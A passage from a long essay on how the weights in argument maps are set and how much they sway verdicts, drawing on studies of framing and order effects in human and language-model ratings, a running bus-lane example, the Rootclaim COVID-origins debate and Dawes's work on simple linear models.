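| Features of the text | How someone wrote the argument | Rewording changes it |
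| A model's stated confidence | The model's reply to one particular prompt | Clusters on a few values |
| Fixed default, such as 0.5 | Nothing | Looks like a measurement |

Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, design functions that turn a user's preferences between arguments into base scores. A ranking gives only the order of the arguments, so the gaps between their scores have to come from the function. If someone ranks the similar lane first, the travel-time model and the falling ridership tied for second, and the survey and the closures last, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 fit that ranking, but so do 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Using the second set instead of the first raises the DF-QuAD verdict from 0.59 to 0.70 and the log-odds verdict from 0.80 to 0.95.

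*Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) describes a disaster-policy system that sets an argument's base score by averaging five features of its text, one of which is its strongest modal verb. Strong verbs score 1.0 and weak ones 0.5, so changing "could" to "must" adds 0.1 to the base score. If the argument about construction closures gained 0.1 from more forceful wording, DF-QuAD would lower the bus-lane verdict from 0.59 to 0.565.

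Asking a language model for its confidence is crude, but more elaborate methods haven't clearly beaten it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three methods that generate ten versions of an argument and measure how much they agree. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and map design, asking directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 and was never significantly worse than the best method. It had the best Brier score in only 18. The study used small, older models and ran each test once, and a method can outperform three others without being well calibrated.

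The same experiments compared a fixed base score of 0.5 for the root claim with one estimated by GPT-4o-mini. The estimated score raised accuracy on the shallowest maps by 7 to 10 percentage points, but it also lets the model's first opinion outweigh the arguments. Under DF-QuAD, for example, a claim that starts at 0.8 stays above 0.5, at 0.56, even if its attacker is 0.3 stronger than its supporter.

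### Stable numbers with nothing behind them

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, describe a system in which AI agents argue about how to label industrial records and a human steward can reject or add arguments. In their worked example, an air-conditioning unit has failed, and the label must be either "sensor drift" or "damper linkage failure". Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores themselves to illustrate the method, without a rubric, a rating study or any outcome data. Any argument the steward adds starts with a score of 0.85, regardless of its content.

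They then checked the arithmetic. The scores settle within ten rounds of calculation, and the same label wins when the coefficient that scales every link changes from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4. They write that these checks establish "numerical stability for this example, not decision validity, calibration ...".

Changing the base scores is a harder test. Before the steward's review, sensor drift leads by 0.907 to 0.839. Its three supporting arguments have base scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80. Lowering each by 0.1 reduces its total to about 0.82, and the other label wins. Nothing in the example shows that 0.70 is a better number than 0.60. (The steward later removes one of those arguments because it cites a bulletin about different units, which settles the matter far more convincingly than any adjustment of the weights.)

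### How wording and order change people's ratings

Suppose the weights come from people who try hard to be accurate. Their answers will still depend partly on the wording of the question.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 70% chose the certain option. When the certain option appeared as "400 people will die", about 20% chose it.

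Later experiments mostly confirm the effect but find it to be smaller. Gaines (2025) recounts in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that a 2014 replication by 36 teams found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. Gaines's own version asked 1,000 Americans about coronavirus restrictions in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications during the pandemic found an effect at least as large as the 2014 one.

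One explanation is that the two descriptions leave out different things. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the 400 deaths. DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this explanation with 81 variants in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. But full descriptions may not remove the effect. FORRT's record of replications of that paper lists a 2026 experiment with 1,697 people in which the effect persisted even when both descriptions were complete. On the bus-lane map, it therefore helps to write "during construction, 20% of riders will leave and 80% will stay", but a careful map-maker would also show some raters the two halves in the opposite order.

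Asking people to choose can also give a different answer from asking them to reject. Eldar Shafir's 1993 experiments included a custody case in which Parent A was average in every way. Parent B had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of the people asked who should get custody, 64% chose Parent B. Of those asked who should be denied it, 55% also chose Parent B. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. Across eight such problems, the totals for the option with more pros and more cons ranged from 110% to 125%. Shafir attributed this to people looking for pros when they choose and cons when they reject.

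This finding is now less secure. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested all eight problems on 1,026 people. Two showed the effect, two showed the opposite and four showed neither, and Parent B's total was 102%. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) replied that the descriptions were out of date, since people now saw the supposedly neutral Parent A as quite a good parent. With newly tested descriptions, two versions of the custody case gave totals of 128% and 119%.

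The effect seems real for some materials, but nobody can predict its size for a new question. A bus lane resembles Parent B because there is more to say for and against it than about leaving the street alone. Suppose asking "why accept the claim?" raised every pro on the map by 0.1, and asking "why reject it?" raised every con by 0.1. The verdict would be 0.62 after the first question and 0.54 after the second under DF-QuAD, and 0.91 and 0.70 under log-odds.

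The order of the arguments matters too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates where one side was correct. They picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers hadn't deliberately added a biasing element, the figures were 75% and 32%, though these come from only 72 judgments. A list that always puts the pros at the top could therefore favour the claim.

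### Weighing a topic instead of a difference

An argument about cost needs to include the size of the difference. Cost is an issue both for a lane that costs 1% more than the alternative and for one that costs twice as much, but the second difference is a hundred times larger. If value rises in proportion to money, the weight on cost should be a hundred times larger too.

People adjust their weights much less than that. Decision analysts use an index that is 0 if people ignore the range altogether and 1 if they adjust fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced it and found an average of 0.34. The way of asking makes a large difference, as Fischer (1995) showed in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*:

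| Question | Example | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | How important is price? | 0.12 |
| Swing | How much does going from the worst price here to the best matter, compared with the same change in mileage? | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | How much more would you pay for the better mileage? | 0.63–0.78 |

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A buyer choosing among three cars priced at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900 gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The usual method scales each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best. The cheapest car then wins with 7.0 points, against 4.1 and 3.0 for the others, although it saves at most $200 and is no better in any other respect. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins easily, by 8.2 to 2.4 and 1.8.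 With an index of 0.62, the level swing questions achieved, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

Monat proposes fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example at the best and worst prices the buyer can imagine, so that a small difference between options produces only a small difference in score. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports an experiment with 336 people in which the weights derived from trade-off questions depended on whether the other attributes were compared with the most important one or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced this bias.

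The simplest precaution on an argument map is to include the size of the effect in the argument. People asked to weight "Long construction closures will drive riders away" may rate how annoying construction is. They can weigh the argument against a claim about a 10% rise in ridership if it is worded as "Closures will last eight months, and a similar closure reduced ridership on another route by 6%."

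### How language models rate arguments

A language model's ratings also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on sixteen scales, such as 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and −5 to +5. They converted every score to a 0–1 scale and compared pairs of scales that differed in one respect. Changing that one feature shifted scores by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high categories. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

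The texts were news sentences, film reviews and online comments, so the result may not carry over exactly to arguments. The comments are probably the closest comparison, because toxicity runs from none to a lot, like the strength of an argument, whereas sentiment runs between two opposites. Toxicity was also the least stable measure, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category. The models were small and ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning helped the open models only slightly.

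The order of arguments can affect models even more than people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a Qwen model judging debates in one set-up was right 89.6% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 58.6% when it came second. For a Gemma model, the figures were 94.8% and 29.3%. Both had been right about 80% of the time before they read any arguments, so debate raised or lowered their accuracy depending on the order.

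A model acting as judge can be sensitive to order without favouring either position on average. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments in legal cases changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and chose the first party 51% of the time. Its 11% may be little more than noise, because without any arguments it gave its more common answer 92% of the time, which implies that two identical runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases. Most of the other models changed their decisions far more often than repetition alone would explain.

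Evidence on length is weaker. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in online debates and compared the rankings with scores from QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. With a plain prompt, agreement was highest for short arguments, and adding worked examples reduced the difference. But QuAD can raise a claim's score even when the claim's attackers are stronger than its supporters, so a model that disagrees with QuAD isn't always wrong.

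A more worrying possibility is that models can't tell good arguments from bad ones. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that an earlier study had classified as strong or weak, and the models' ratings didn't reliably reflect the difference. The classification came from research on people, though, and an argument that persuades people isn't necessarily good evidence.

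Confidence scores tend to bunch together. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities and got only eight different values. About 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. If a model gave all five arguments on the bus-lane map 0.95, the verdict would be 0.50 under DF-QuAD, 0.74 under quadratic energy and 0.975 under log-odds. It would depend only on the rule and on the number of arguments on each side.

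*ARGORA* (2026), a system that combines arguments from several models, is designed to prevent this. It rates each argument's relevance, evidence and logic separately, averages the three and excludes scores of exactly 0 or 1. The prompt also includes a warning against inflated scores. These steps can spread the scores out, but they can't establish that an argument scored 0.7 deserves more weight than one scored 0.6.

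Replacing numbers with words brings back the problem of converting between them. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people take "possible" to mean about 37% on average, while language models take it to mean about 51%. If a planner calls an argument "possible" and a model turns the word into a number, that number will be, on average, about 14 percentage points higher than the planner meant.

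### Scoring the claim and its negation

Anyone can test for some of these errors without knowing whether the claim will come true. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The test is to have the system build and score a map for each separately, then check the sum.

DF-QuAD itself passes. Negating the ridership claim turns its pros into cons and its cons into pros. The pools are then 0.70 for and 0.88 against, and the score falls from its base of 0.5 to 0.41. The two verdicts, 0.59 and 0.41, add up to 1. This holds for any arguments and weights, provided the two base scores also add up to 1, so a claim that starts at 0.3 needs a negation that starts at 0.7. Quadratic energy (0.63 and 0.37) and log-odds (0.80 and 0.20) also pass. If separately generated maps fail under one of these rules, the problem must be in the arguments or the numbers,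 including the base scores.

The rule that Amgoud and Ben-Naim designed to satisfy all thirteen of their principles does not pass. It comes close on the bus-lane map, where it gives 0.573 and 0.436, but if one side leads by 3 instead of 0.6, it gives 0.85 and 0.29. Anyone using an unfamiliar rule should first swap the two sides of a single map by hand to find out how much of a failure comes from the formula.

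Suppose a model builds a map for "ridership will not be at least 10% higher". It supports this negation with the years of falling ridership, rated 0.6, the closures, rated 0.5, and a new argument that drivers will ignore the lane, rated 0.4. It lists the similar lane and the travel-time model as opposing arguments, rated 0.5 each, but omits the rider survey. DF-QuAD gives this map 0.565. The scores for the claim and its negation add up to 1.155, and a cut-off of 0.5 would label both true.

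We can find the cause by keeping the second list of arguments but restoring the original weights wherever an argument appears on both maps. The negation then scores 0.51, up from 0.41, so changing the list added 0.10 and changing the weights added the remaining 0.055. The list is the bigger problem, because each map was built by searching harder for support than for objections. The obvious repair is to merge the two lists and rate every argument once.

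The negation needs careful wording. "Ridership will fall" is not the negation of "ridership will be at least 10% higher", because both are false if ridership rises by 5%. Building each map several times also helps, because it shows how much the scores vary by chance. If two maps for the same claim differ by 0.1, a total of 1.1 for the claim and its negation could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues ran a version of this test on single answers instead of maps, using 480 pairs of statements and negations about short texts. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but the totals from Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities were off by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", the average error was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Jev, a commercial model designed to return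 probabilities instead of text, was off by 0.064, about five times as much as its random variation would explain. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed almost perfectly, so not all language models have this weakness. But a model that passes on single questions can still fail on maps, because it also has to generate the arguments it rates.

Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a system that gave every claim 0.5 would pass every time, as would one that made the same mistake in both maps, such as trusting a faulty passenger count. The test also assumes that scores are probabilities. If they are degrees of justification, a claim and its negation could both reasonably score low when there is little evidence either way, although a rule such as DF-QuAD can't represent that on a single map.

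### Varying the weights

Someone who can't defend choosing 0.6 over 0.5 or 0.7 can calculate how much the verdict varies across that range. Under all three rules, a stronger pro never lowers the verdict and a stronger con never raises it, so two calculations are enough on a map like this one. Setting every pro to its minimum and every con to its maximum gives the lowest verdict, and doing the opposite gives the highest.

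| What varies | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Each argument by ±0.1 | 0.495–0.68 | 0.505–0.77 | 0.52–0.94 |
| Each argument and the root claim by ±0.1 | 0.40–0.74 | 0.41–0.82 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Each argument by ±0.2 | 0.39–0.77 | 0.43–0.86 | 0.22–0.99 |

A range of ±0.1 is modest, since Jo and colleagues got an average shift of that size just by changing the rating scale. A better range would come from the map itself. Several raters would score the arguments in both orders and on two scales, and the spread of answers for each argument would be its range.

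Varying one weight at a time shows where more research would help. Under DF-QuAD, changing the strength of the similar lane by 0.1 moves the verdict by only 0.015, while the same change to the falling ridership moves it by 0.03. The similar lane is the strongest argument, but it has less effect here because two other pros already provide much of the same support. A planner with limited time should look into the falling ridership first.

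These intervals cover only errors in the weights. The log-odds interval of 0.52 to 0.94 assumes that the three pros are independent and that nobody has left out the free fares in the other city.

### Whether rough weights are good enough

The intervals also rest on the worst-case assumption that every error pushes the verdict in the same direction. Defenders of rough weights can object that some arguments will get too much weight and others too little, so most of the error will cancel. Models that give every factor equal weight often predict well, which supports this objection. Even Monat, who thinks people's weights are badly adjusted, grants that this often leaves the final choice unchanged.

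If the errors are independent, the objection is largely right about the bus lane. When each strength is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.1 of its stated value, about 90% of the DF-QuAD verdicts lie between 0.55 and 0.63, a much narrower interval than 0.495 to 0.68. Some shared errors also cancel. A rater who rates everything 0.1 too high changes the verdict only from 0.59 to 0.57, because both sides gain.

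Cancellation helps less when the verdict is meant as a probability, because log-odds rules add the arguments instead of averaging them, so the errors accumulate. If a map had five arguments about as strong as those on the bus-lane map, and the true probability were 0.5, independent errors of up to 0.1 would put most verdicts between 0.36 and 0.64. With twenty such arguments, the range would be about 0.24 to 0.76. When one side is far ahead, errors of this size rarely change which side wins, but they still change the odds.

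Errors that favour one side do the most damage. Placing the pros first, asking only for reasons to accept the claim, or describing the closures in terms of the riders who stay could each raise the ratings of the pros or lower those of the cons, and adding more arguments presented in the same way wouldn't help. Reversing the order and wording for half of the ratings makes about half of these errors favour the other side, so they can cancel out, though it doesn't correct any individual rating.

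## What happened when six analyses weighed the origin of COVID-19

Even small changes to the weights can greatly alter the bus-lane verdict. In a debate about the origin of COVID-19, the weights people gave the same evidence differed by factors of thousands.

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf has been developing a method called Rootclaim since 2016. It answers disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios, so it works like the log-odds rule, except that its users estimate the ratios directly. A Rootclaim analysis of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer, for example, started from the 14% of Russian men in their sixties who have it. It divided the odds of cancer by 4 because Putin hadn't disappeared from public life for long periods, divided them by 2 because he hadn't lost his hair, and multiplied them by 6 because his face had swollen. After further adjustments, it put the chance that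 he doesn't have cancer at 86%.

Wilf offers to bet $100,000 against anyone who disputes a Rootclaim conclusion. Peter Miller took the bet to dispute its conclusion that the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Miller, a programmer and physics student, had never debated before and was staking a large part of his net worth. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held both sides' money, describes the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

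### The debate and the verdict

Wilf and Miller agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. They paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate took 15 hours over three sessions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf in the session on genetics.

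Miller argued for zoonosis, a natural jump from animals to people. The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The market also sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Wilf's side pointed to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major centre of coronavirus research in the same city. In 2018 the institute had joined a grant proposal to add furin cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. These sites help a virus infect the airways. The funder rejected the proposal, but the COVID-19 virus has such a site, formed by an insertion of 12 genetic letters that its closest known relative lacks.

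Both judges decided for Miller. In a separate study of the question, a group of experienced forecasters put the chance of zoonosis at 75%. Alexander's estimate rose from close to 50% before the debate to 90% after it.

### Six results from one debate

Wilf, Miller, both judges and two viewers, Alexander and Daniel Filan, each turned the evidence into factors and multiplied them. This table condenses Alexander's comparison of their figures. Factors that multiply the odds favour a laboratory leak, and factors that divide them favour zoonosis.

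| Analyst | Starting odds for a leak | First known cases at the market | Early variants | Steps in making the virus | Everything else | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4.4 | ÷ 4,000 | ÷ 2,000 | ÷ 1 billion | ÷ 270,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for zoonosis |
| Wilf | 80 | ÷ 2 | No change | ÷ 5 | × 67 | 530 to 1 for a leak |
| Stansifer | 128 | ÷ 2,000 | No change | ÷ 333 | × 4 | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
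| Van Treuren | 165 | ÷ 1,000 | No change | ÷ 2,000 | × 43 | 285 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Alexander | 16 | ÷ 500 | ÷ 3.3 | ÷ 6 | × 38 | 17 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Filan | 5 | ÷ 333 | × 16 | ÷ 25 | × 4 | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |

The results span 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's, they span about six (Alexander says about seven), and the four people who weren't debating still differ by a factor of 77 (Alexander says 50). A factor of 16 is enough to lower a probability from 80% to 20%.

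During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak, to show where the evidence would lead without any allowance for human error. Miller answered with odds of about 10²⁵ to 1 against one, also unadjusted. Alexander's comparison used adjusted figures for Wilf but unadjusted ones for Miller, who had never produced adjusted figures. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for making Miller look unreasonable and said the extreme odds had been a joke at Rootclaim's expense. With Wilf's unadjusted figure, the six results would span nearly 30 orders of magnitude.

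### Where the factors diverge

The starting odds compare the annual chance that a natural coronavirus pandemic begins in Wuhan with the annual chance that a leak from the institute causes one, assuming the institute had the virus. Wilf expected a natural pandemic every 20 years, with a 1.5% chance of it starting in Wuhan, so the first chance is 0.075% a year. He estimated a 15% chance of a leak each year and a 40% chance that a leak would spread, so the second is 6% a year, or 80 times the first.

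Stansifer expected a natural pandemic only every 160 years. The difference comes mostly from which past events count as comparable. Van Treuren started with the six coronaviruses found in humans over 20 years, a rate of 30% a year. None of them had spread like COVID-19, so he multiplied that rate by 5%, a figure he took from the five flu pandemics that had each killed more than 200,000 people in about a century. He admitted this was a gross simplification. His calculation also treats 5% as the share of new viruses that can cause a pandemic, but it is the number of flu pandemics per year.

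A disagreement about comparison classes also explains the market column. About 1 in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked as a vendor at the market, so Miller gave a leak a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. He put the chance at 0.4 under zoonosis, because 7 of the 17 shops selling wildlife in Wuhan were in that market. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 1 in 4,000. Wilf looked instead at outbreaks in places that had temporarily eliminated the virus. Several began at markets, including the Xinfadi market in Beijing, which didn't sell raccoon dogs. Miller replied that infected imports, such as frozen fish, had caused those outbreaks, and that the virus had spread through the Huanan market no faster than elsewhere.

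Neither comparison fits well. Counting vendors assumes that a case anywhere in Wuhan was equally likely to start a cluster that doctors would notice. Listing market outbreaks doesn't show how often infected people visited markets without starting one.

Much of the dispute depends on this factor. If the other analysts had used Wilf's factor, Alexander's result would have been 15 to 1 for a leak, Filan's 7 to 1 and van Treuren's 1.8 to 1, while Stansifer's would have been 1.3 to 1 for zoonosis. If Wilf had used van Treuren's, his result would have been almost exactly even. Wilf was therefore largely right to argue, in his April 2024 reply *COVID origins debate*, that the case for zoonosis rested on the market. But his confident conclusion also depended on treating the market as weak evidence.

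Multiplying the probabilities of many dependent steps as if they were independent can make the result too low, as the column on making the virus shows. Miller estimated the chances that the institute did this kind of research (0.4), had a suitable starting virus (0.001), chose to work on it (0.1) and built the tools to modify it (0.01). Four more steps brought the product to one in a billion. But a laboratory that had the virus and chose to work on it would be much more likely to build the tools. One crude correction takes the square root of the second factor, the cube root of the third, and so on. This changes one in a billion to about one in 1,300, though no theory supports those roots.

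Van Treuren and Wilf disagreed mainly about the starting virus. Van Treuren was sure the institute had unpublished viruses, but gave a 1% chance that one was close enough to the COVID-19 virus. Wilf put that chance at 50%.

The estimates in the early variants column depend on which evidence each person counted. The virus soon split into two variants, A and B, and A more closely resembles the related bat viruses. Every confirmed market case was B, which Filan counted as 16 to 1 evidence for a leak. The first known A cases were close to the market, which Miller counted as 50 to 1 evidence for zoonosis. Filan and Miller each gave the other's fact no weight, while Alexander counted both. Miller also counted two other facts about the variants' genetics, so he and Filan differ by a factor of 32,000 on this evidence.

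### Capping factors for model error

Wilf thinks factors like 1 in 10,000 are rarely justified outside well-understood subjects, because they ignore the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. If m is the chance that a model is wrong, p the probability the model gives the evidence, and q the probability of the evidence if the model is wrong, then

P(evidence | hypothesis) = (1 − m) × p + m × q

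For example, a DNA profile might match a random innocent person one time in a billion. But if a laboratory mistake or planted evidence makes an innocent suspect match once in a thousand cases, a match multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1,000 instead of a billion.

The same correction would greatly weaken Miller's market factor. Suppose there is a 5% chance (m) that counting vendors is the wrong approach, and that in that case an outbreak caused by a leak has a 1 in 10 chance (q) of first appearing at the market. The overall probability of it first appearing there rises from 0.0001 to 0.0051, and the factor falls from 4,000 to 78. With a 1% chance of error, the factor would be about 360. The exact number of vendors then hardly matters, but the result depends heavily on m and q, which are both guesses.

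Small factors need much less correction. On the bus-lane map, suppose the other city was certain to see a rise if the claim is true and had a 25% chance of seeing one if it is false, which gives a ratio of 4. A 5% chance that faulty passenger counts would have shown a rise either way lowers that ratio only to about 3.5.

The physicist Michael Weissman, who thinks a leak is much more likely, defends this approach in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He admits that he was wrong to estimate that an unusual genetic sequence in the furin cleavage site had a 1 in 1,500 chance of arising naturally. He had assumed that the site would resemble the rest of the virus. He raised his estimate to about 1 in 50 because of evidence that the site arose as a single insertion.

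Weissman also lists six conditions that the market evidence depends on, such as complete reporting of early cases, and argues that the market factor can't exceed the odds that all of them hold. That limit is too strict, because even if the model is wrong, a leak would probably first appear somewhere other than the market. In the example above, the odds that the model is right are 19 to 1, but the factor is 78.

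Alexander accepts the need for a cap but warns against making it too low. Someone could list a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and give each only a 1% chance. If these failures were independent, the chance of a sunrise would be only 37%. Alexander's market factor began at 10,000. He divided it by 4 because the market was only part of Wuhan's exposure to wildlife. He then divided it by 5, mainly because Wilf disagreed so strongly, though other people would have chosen a different number.

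Wilf also argued that large factors on both sides usually mean someone has made a mistake. Probability theory supports him, because evidence that favours a false hypothesis by 10,000 to 1 or more can turn up by chance at most once in 10,000 cases. So if an analysis has 10,000 to 1 evidence for a leak and 10,000 to 1 evidence for zoonosis, either something very unlikely happened or at least one factor is wrong. This limit doesn't apply to evidence that people picked out afterwards because it looked striking. For example, if a virus has fifty independent features, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a 1 in 50 coincidence.

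### Whether the judges misapplied the method

In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf complained that he had capped his factors and Miller hadn't. He wrote that when the judges couldn't decide between them, they reached a kind of average, which favoured the side with the more extreme numbers.

The complaint about unequal caps is reasonable. Wilf said he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he used one in 20. Stansifer used the same factor and van Treuren used 25. If Stansifer and van Treuren had used a million, their results would both have favoured a leak. This shows how much mixing capped and uncapped factors can distort a result, though it doesn't make a million the right number, since Miller had examples of similar insertions in other natural viruses.

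The judges' figures don't look like averages, though. For the market, Miller divided the odds by 4,000 and Wilf by 2, which puts the midpoint on a logarithmic scale at about 89. The judges divided by 2,000 and 1,000, much closer to Miller.

Neither judge relied on the calculation alone. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding a calculation. He doubted that the method was appropriate at all, but he had criticised Rootclaim's calculation and thought it fair to attempt his own. Van Treuren reasoned both intuitively and with numbers, and was relieved that the answers agreed. He wrote that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide intuition in the choice of evidence and values. The comparison of the six analyses supports his view, since it makes the disagreement about the market easy to find but gives no reason to prefer one factor to another.

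Alexander was just as cautious about his own calculation. An early version, which contained errors, put the probability of zoonosis at 99.999%. He planned to ignore that result and keep believing zoonosis was about 90% likely.

### A calculation that favours a leak

The economist Andrew Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, multiplied four factors, all favouring a leak:

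| Evidence | Factor |
|---|---|
| The outbreak began in China | 2.3 |
| Within China, it began in Wuhan | 20 |
| Where and when cases without a known market link appeared | 27 |
| Where and when market vendors fell ill | 12 |
| Product | About 14,900 |

Miller and both judges treated the early cases at the market as strong evidence for zoonosis. Levin's last two factors also come from early cases, but they favour a leak by 324 to 1. He describes both as conditional on the outbreak being in Wuhan, so multiplying them assumes that, for a given origin, the pattern among vendors is independent of the pattern among other patients. Even Weissman doesn't consider Levin's models especially reliable.

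The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, said he hadn't studied the details and didn't know whether the conclusion was sound, but he saw two general difficulties with such calculations. Someone has to choose what counts as data, and "laboratory leak" and "zoonosis" each cover many scenarios.

When a hypothesis covers several scenarios, the probability of the evidence under it depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose half the leak scenarios involve an engineered virus and half a natural one that researchers had collected. If the 12-letter insertion is 50 times as probable with engineering as under zoonosis, but only as probable with a collected virus as under zoonosis, it favors a leak by a factor of 25.5, the average of 50 and 1. After counting the insertion, the analyst must assign engineering 98% of the leak hypothesis's probability and use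 that share when weighing the missing starting virus. An analyst who assumed engineering for the insertion and a collected virus for the missing starting virus would get a number that fits neither scenario.

### Later corrections and what remains unknown

Some of the evidence has changed since the debate. A 2022 paper in *Science* concluded that the virus probably entered humans twice, which fitted Miller's account of the two variants. In *An Article in Science on Covid Origins Contains a Fundamental Error*, Weissman argues that correcting a mistake in the paper's Bayesian reasoning reverses that result. The paper's calculation required a much more specific outcome from a single introduction than from two. Weissman compares this to asking how likely one suspect is to drive a car and how likely another is to drive a blue Toyota. The correction weakens part of the evidence on variants, but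 a single introduction could still have happened at the market.

Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, disputes the market evidence too. In the main analysis of early cases in Wuhan, only 35 of 155 had a known link to the market, whereas one report on the Beijing outbreak linked all 377 cases to the Xinfadi market. Weissman takes this as a sign that the virus was already spreading elsewhere in Wuhan. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because outbreaks like Beijing's happened during partial lockdowns, when there were fewer other cases. His argument applies only to the market account, not to zoonosis in general.

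As of March 2026, Wikipedia's *COVID-19 lab leak theory* describes the virus's origin as not definitively known, though the available evidence supports a natural one. The six analyses therefore show how much people can disagree when they apply the same method, but not whose odds were calibrated. Even a definite answer would supply only one outcome, which is too few to judge calibration. The agreement among the four people who weren't debating doesn't settle the matter either, since they had all heard the same arguments and sometimes used the same figures.

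Alexander suggested a test that doesn't require knowing the answer. Wilf could train five people in Rootclaim, have them analyse the same question without comparing notes, and see whether they reach similar odds. Wilf doubted this would convince many people, but had no better idea. The five could still agree on a wrong answer, for instance if they all chose the same poor comparison class for the market. But if their odds differed by factors of thousands, at most one could be close to the right number.

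## Whether structured weighing makes people's judgments more accurate

Nobody knows which of the six COVID-19 analyses came closest to the truth. For decades, though, psychologists have compared formulas with human judgment on questions whose answers they could check, and the formulas have usually been more accurate, even with very crude weights. These comparisons are the best evidence for weighing reasons by formula, but the evidence is much weaker for questions like the one about the bus lane.

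### Where simple formulas beat experts

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared experts with formulas that add up a few attributes using unoptimised weights. For example, the psychology department at the University of Oregon wanted to predict how its faculty would later rate graduate students. One formula put each student's admission-test score, college grades and college selectivity on a common scale and weighted them equally.

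This table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows the correlation for weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
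| Grades of the same students (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted outcomes more accurately than the judges in every comparison, and more accurately than the fitted weights in three out of four. Even random weights were more accurate than the judges on average, provided that each attribute counted in the right direction. The last row is the least certain because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with outcomes for only 23 students. With a sample that small, the true correlation between the committee's ratings and outcomes could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

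Dawes argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

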